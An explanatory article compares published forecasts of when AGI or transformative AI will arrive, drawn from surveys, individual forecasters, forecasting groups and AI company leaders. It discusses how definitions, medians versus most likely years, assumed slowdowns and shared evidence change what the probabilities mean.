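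In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, 1,714 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a combined 10% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. A straight line between the two gives 12% by 2028 and 20% by 2032. AI Impacts told the researchers to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

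### Individual forecasters and company leaders

In 2025, Todd put the chance of AGI by around 2030 at about 50%, said his estimate varied from 30% to 80%, and called anything under 10% overconfident. In the October 2026 text for 80,000 Hours, he gives a 40% chance to AI having transformative effects within the next few years, 30% to this happening later but before 2036, and 30% to everything else. He says these numbers can easily move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

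If the first scenario covers 2027 to 2029 and the probability is spread evenly across the years in each period, Todd's figures come to about 27% by 2028 and 55% by 2032. His new fast scenario seems to end sooner than "around 2030" did, so the change from 50% to 40% doesn't mean he has become more sceptical.

In spring 2026, the forecasting group Sentinel published median forecasts from five of its members: 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050. Croxton (2026) reports in *'I was seriously wrong'* that the group later moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027.

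Others avoid percentages. In July 2026, Wiblin said fully automated AI research was imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028 if trends continued, about a year earlier than he had said in January. He still saw a real chance that it would take until the mid-2030s. He quoted Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who works on AI governance for the US government, who wrote in a personal capacity in March that "1–4 year timelines are consistent with existing trends". Christiano was saying that the data don't rule out transformative AI between 2027 and 2030, which is a much weaker claim than saying it will probably arrive then.

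Company leaders also give rough timelines. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2025 that powerful capabilities were two to three years away, and in January 2026 that AI better than humans at essentially everything "cannot possibly be more than a few years" away if the exponential trend continued. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "probably 3–5 years" in January 2025 and "a few years" in June 2026. Both statements point to roughly 2028–2030, so his date has hardly changed. Sam Altman of OpenAI went further in July 2026, saying that "we are, like, in the singularity now".

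The table groups the forecasts by what they predict, starting with automated AI research. "Calculated" marks figures interpolated or inferred from a forecaster's other numbers.

| Forecaster | Date | What is forecast | By 2028 | By 2032 | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Over 50% by 2027 | — | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
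| Mowshowitz | Late 2026 | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | — | — |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI that builds its own successor | At least 60% | — | No human involvement |
| Wiblin | July 2026 | Fully automated AI research | "Plausible" | — | Trends continue |
| Greenblatt | 2025 | Fully automated AI research | 15% | 45% | — |
| Alexander | 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027 | — | — |
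| Todd | 2025 | AGI | — | About 50% by around 2030 | — |
| Todd | Oct 2026 | AI with transformative effects | 27% (calculated) | 55% (calculated) | No major pause |
| Christiano | March 2026 | Transformative AI | Consistent with trends | — | — |
| Metaculus | Feb 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | Over 50% (calculated) | — | Fixed tests |
| Metaculus | Feb 2026 | "General AI" | Under 50% (calculated) | Just under 50% (calculated) | Fixed tests, including robotics |
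| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | 35–65% by 2027 | — | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Sentinel | Nov 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 50% (calculated, if its date is a median) | — | — |
| Amodei | Jan 2026 | AI better than humans at essentially everything | "A few years" at most | — | Exponential trend continues |
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | AI better than 90% of professionals | 4% (calculated) | 10% (calculated) | Most panellists agree it exists |
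| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Machines better at every task | 12% (calculated) | 20% (calculated) | Science continues undisrupted |
| Bouchard | Nov 2025 | AGI that learns quickly from little data | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | — |

### How a definition moves the date

Alexander's forecasts show how much a forecast depends on the definition of AGI, because they all come from the same person. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he estimates how long it will take to get from AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He gives a 25% chance that it will take less than one year, a 50% chance that it will take less than four, and a 75% chance that it will take less than ten.

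If the first kind of AI arrives at the end of 2027, the second kind would have an even chance of arriving by the end of 2031. The overall chance that the second kind exists by the end of 2028 would be 25% × 25%, or about 6%, plus a little for cases in which the first kind arrives at some other time. Alexander could therefore put the probability of AGI at 25% or at under 10%, depending on which kind of AI the person asking meant.

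Survey wording can move a date even further. The AI Impacts medians for machines doing every task and for the full automation of labour are 69 years apart. The researchers surveyed gave the first a 10% chance by 2027 and the second a 10% chance by 2037. Slow adoption doesn't explain the difference, because both questions were about what machines could do, not whether anyone would use them. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that did every task better than people could also do every job. The gap therefore shows that many respondents had no settled view of when either would happen.

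### The most likely year and the median

Someone can name 2027 as the most likely year for AGI and still think it will probably arrive later. Suppose AGI has a 12% chance of arriving in each year from 2027 onwards, if it has not already arrived. The most likely single year is 2027, because AGI can first arrive in a later year only if it has not arrived in the years before. But the chance that it does not arrive in 2027 is 88%, and the chance that it has arrived by the end of a given year first passes 50% in 2032.

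Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) saying that 2027 had been their most likely year, not their median. In *50* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview, Lifland says the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing.

A median also doesn't show how uncertain a forecaster is. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's 80% range for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195, and Lifland's ran from 2028 to 2165. The forecasts of Sentinel's members were similarly spread out. The earliest date any of them gave a 10% chance was October 2027, while at least one gave a 10% chance to "never".

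### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

The AI Futures Project's percentages are for a world in which companies develop AI as fast as they technically can. To forecast what will actually happen, readers have to adjust them for slowdowns by governments and companies.

Macroscopic Ventures commissioned forecasters at the Swift Centre to estimate the chance that deliberate pacing will delay TED-AI. Oscar reports in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* that they gave a 19% chance of a delay of a year or more. Adding their full set of estimates to the AI Futures forecasts makes the median date for TED-AI seven to nine months later.

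A delay of at least a year would push any arrival in 2027 into 2028 or later. Removing 19% of the AI Futures Project's 35–65% leaves about 28–53% by the end of 2027, before subtracting anything for shorter delays. Both this calculation and Oscar's assume that a slowdown is equally likely however soon AGI would otherwise arrive. If governments are more likely to act when they expect AGI soon, the correction should be larger for the earliest dates.

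The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that LEAP's experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that a major government will restrict an AI release by 2030. Such a restriction is much easier to bring about than a year's delay, because a government could block one product while its developer continued training the next model.

### How quickly the forecasts go out of date

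Most forecasts in the table predate METR's November assessment of Anthropic, and the AI Impacts survey predates reasoning models. LEAP's forecasts are only a few months old but already look dated. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. If METR's usual ratio between its 50% and 80% time horizons still holds, GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon was already about seven to ten hours in September 2026.

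This doesn't mean that the panel would now move its AGI date forward by four years. Its forecast of AI's importance in 2040 changed only slightly between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. On a ten-point scale where electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9, the average expert's rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Nearly three-quarters of the panellists who answered both times stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

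Superforecasters as a group seem to have changed their minds more. According to *Futures of Intelligence*, an earlier panel of 43 superforecasters gave AGI a 12% chance by 2043. The same multiplication used for the experts gives about 40% by 2047 for LEAP's superforecasters. The comparison is rough because different people answered different questions, but the four extra years alone would hardly explain such a large increase.

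Bouchard (2025), in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, gave a much lower estimate, 0.1%, based partly on language models' failure to produce a single correct and novel idea in any academic field. The mathematical proofs of 2026 have removed that evidence. But even if the proofs were 20 times as likely in a world that gets AGI by 2032 as in one that doesn't, the estimate would rise only to about 2%. In a later footnote, Bouchard had lowered the estimate to under 0.02% for AGI by the end of 2034.

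Critics of short forecasts often cite a survey from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In its March 2025 report, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question had no date and covered only current approaches, so a researcher who expected a new method in 2027 and AGI in 2030 could have answered with the majority. The 76% is also a share of respondents, so subtracting it from 100% does not give a probability of AGI.

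Since then, reinforcement learning has grown from a tiny part of training compute to more than half. Whether that counts as scaling a current approach depends on what each respondent meant, since the first reasoning models were only months old when the report came out. If it does count, scaling has achieved more in mathematics and programming than many sceptics thought possible, though the models still struggle with messy work. If it counts as a new method, the progress since 2025 is compatible with the majority's answer and supports Todd's expectation that researchers will find new drivers of progress, but it is weak evidence on whether the old ones were enough.

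### How independent are the forecasters?

Many of these forecasters rely on the same few measurements. The AI Futures Project says METR's assessment was the largest single influence on its November forecast. Todd extrapolates METR's time horizons, and Wiblin says the Epoch Capabilities Index is the indicator of frontier progress he cares about most.

The forecasters also influence one another. Alexander helped to write *AI 2027*. Todd co-founded the organisation Wiblin works for, sits on the LEAP panel, and says the AI Futures Project has one of the best track records. Wiblin says his change of view in 2026 was fairly typical of the people he reads.

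Treating forecasts based on the same evidence as independent can make a reader far too confident. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% chance of AGI by some date and decides that METR's assessment doubles the odds, which raises the estimate to 33%. If the reader then doubles the odds again for each of four forecasters who changed their minds because of that assessment, the estimate rises to about 89%, even though the forecasters added no new evidence.

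Forecasters can still disagree when they share evidence. Members of the AI Futures Project used the same data and the same model, yet their probabilities of TED-AI by the end of 2027 range from 35% to 65%. Bouchard deliberately avoided copying others, dismissing a wish to give a more cautious number as just "a desire to herd". This makes the forecast more independent, though not more accurate.

Incentives differ from group to group:

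- Company leaders need investors, customers and recruits, all of whom are easier to attract if AGI seems close. Anthropic is also preparing to sell shares to the public.
- 80,000 Hours encourages readers to work on the risks of AI, and the article containing Todd's forecast ends with advice on how to do so.
- The AI Futures Project wants a pause, which seems more urgent if AGI could arrive in 2027. It also has a reputation for accuracy to protect and has published grades for its own predictions.
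- Academic researchers may lose funding or status if a few companies can reach AGI by scaling up. Others have built careers on the methods those companies use.
- Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that usually resolved within a few years. Nobody can check a forecast for 2050 soon enough for it to affect their standing.

None of these incentives shows that a forecast is wrong. Company leaders have the most obvious reason to exaggerate, but over the past 18 months they were only slightly too optimistic.

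Forecasters are also self-selected. People who think AGI is imminent have much more reason to forecast on Metaculus, or to join an AI company or a forecasting group, than people who think it is a century away. Todd says the people who know most about the technology seem to expect AGI soonest. That may be partly because of what they know, and partly because people who already expected AGI chose to learn about it. LEAP reduces this problem by inviting economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists, though many of the economists and policy researchers follow AI less closely.

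### The range for each date

Greenblatt gives the lowest probability of automated AI research by 2028, 15%, but made that estimate before the advances of 2026. Clark gives at least 60%, and the AI Futures Project gives more than 50% for a year earlier. Only Greenblatt gives a direct estimate for 2032, which is 45%. Clark's and the AI Futures Project's probabilities for 2032 must be at least as high as those they give for earlier dates.

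Forecasters disagree much more about AI that outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive work. LEAP panellists' answers imply about 4% by 2028 and 10% by 2032, while members of the AI Futures Project give at least 35–65% for both dates if nobody slows development. LEAP's milestone requires AI better than 90% of professionals, whereas the AI Futures Project's milestone, TED-AI, requires AI better than the very best. On skill alone, LEAP's milestone should come first, so the two groups disagree even more than their percentages suggest. LEAP also limits cost and requires most panellists to agree that the milestone has been met, which could explain a gap of a few years, but hardly the decades between the medians.

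No forecast in the table exactly matches the definition of AGI as AI that equals or beats humans at most cognitive tasks. Alexander's 25% by the end of 2027 is probably the closest, and his probability for the end of 2028 must be at least that high. Todd's calculated 27% and 55% are for AI with transformative effects, which might arrive before or after AGI defined this way.

Forecasts for more demanding milestones still set a minimum for the probability of AGI. An AI that beats top experts at virtually everything also beats ordinary people at most things, so anyone who gives TED-AI a 50% chance must give AGI at least 50%. By this definition, the forecasts of the AI Futures Project's members imply minimums of 35–65% by 2028 if there is no slowdown. The LEAP experts' forecasts imply minimums of only a few per cent by 2028 and about 10% by 2032. Their actual estimates for this easier milestone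 could be much higher, but the panel's AGI question did not cover it.
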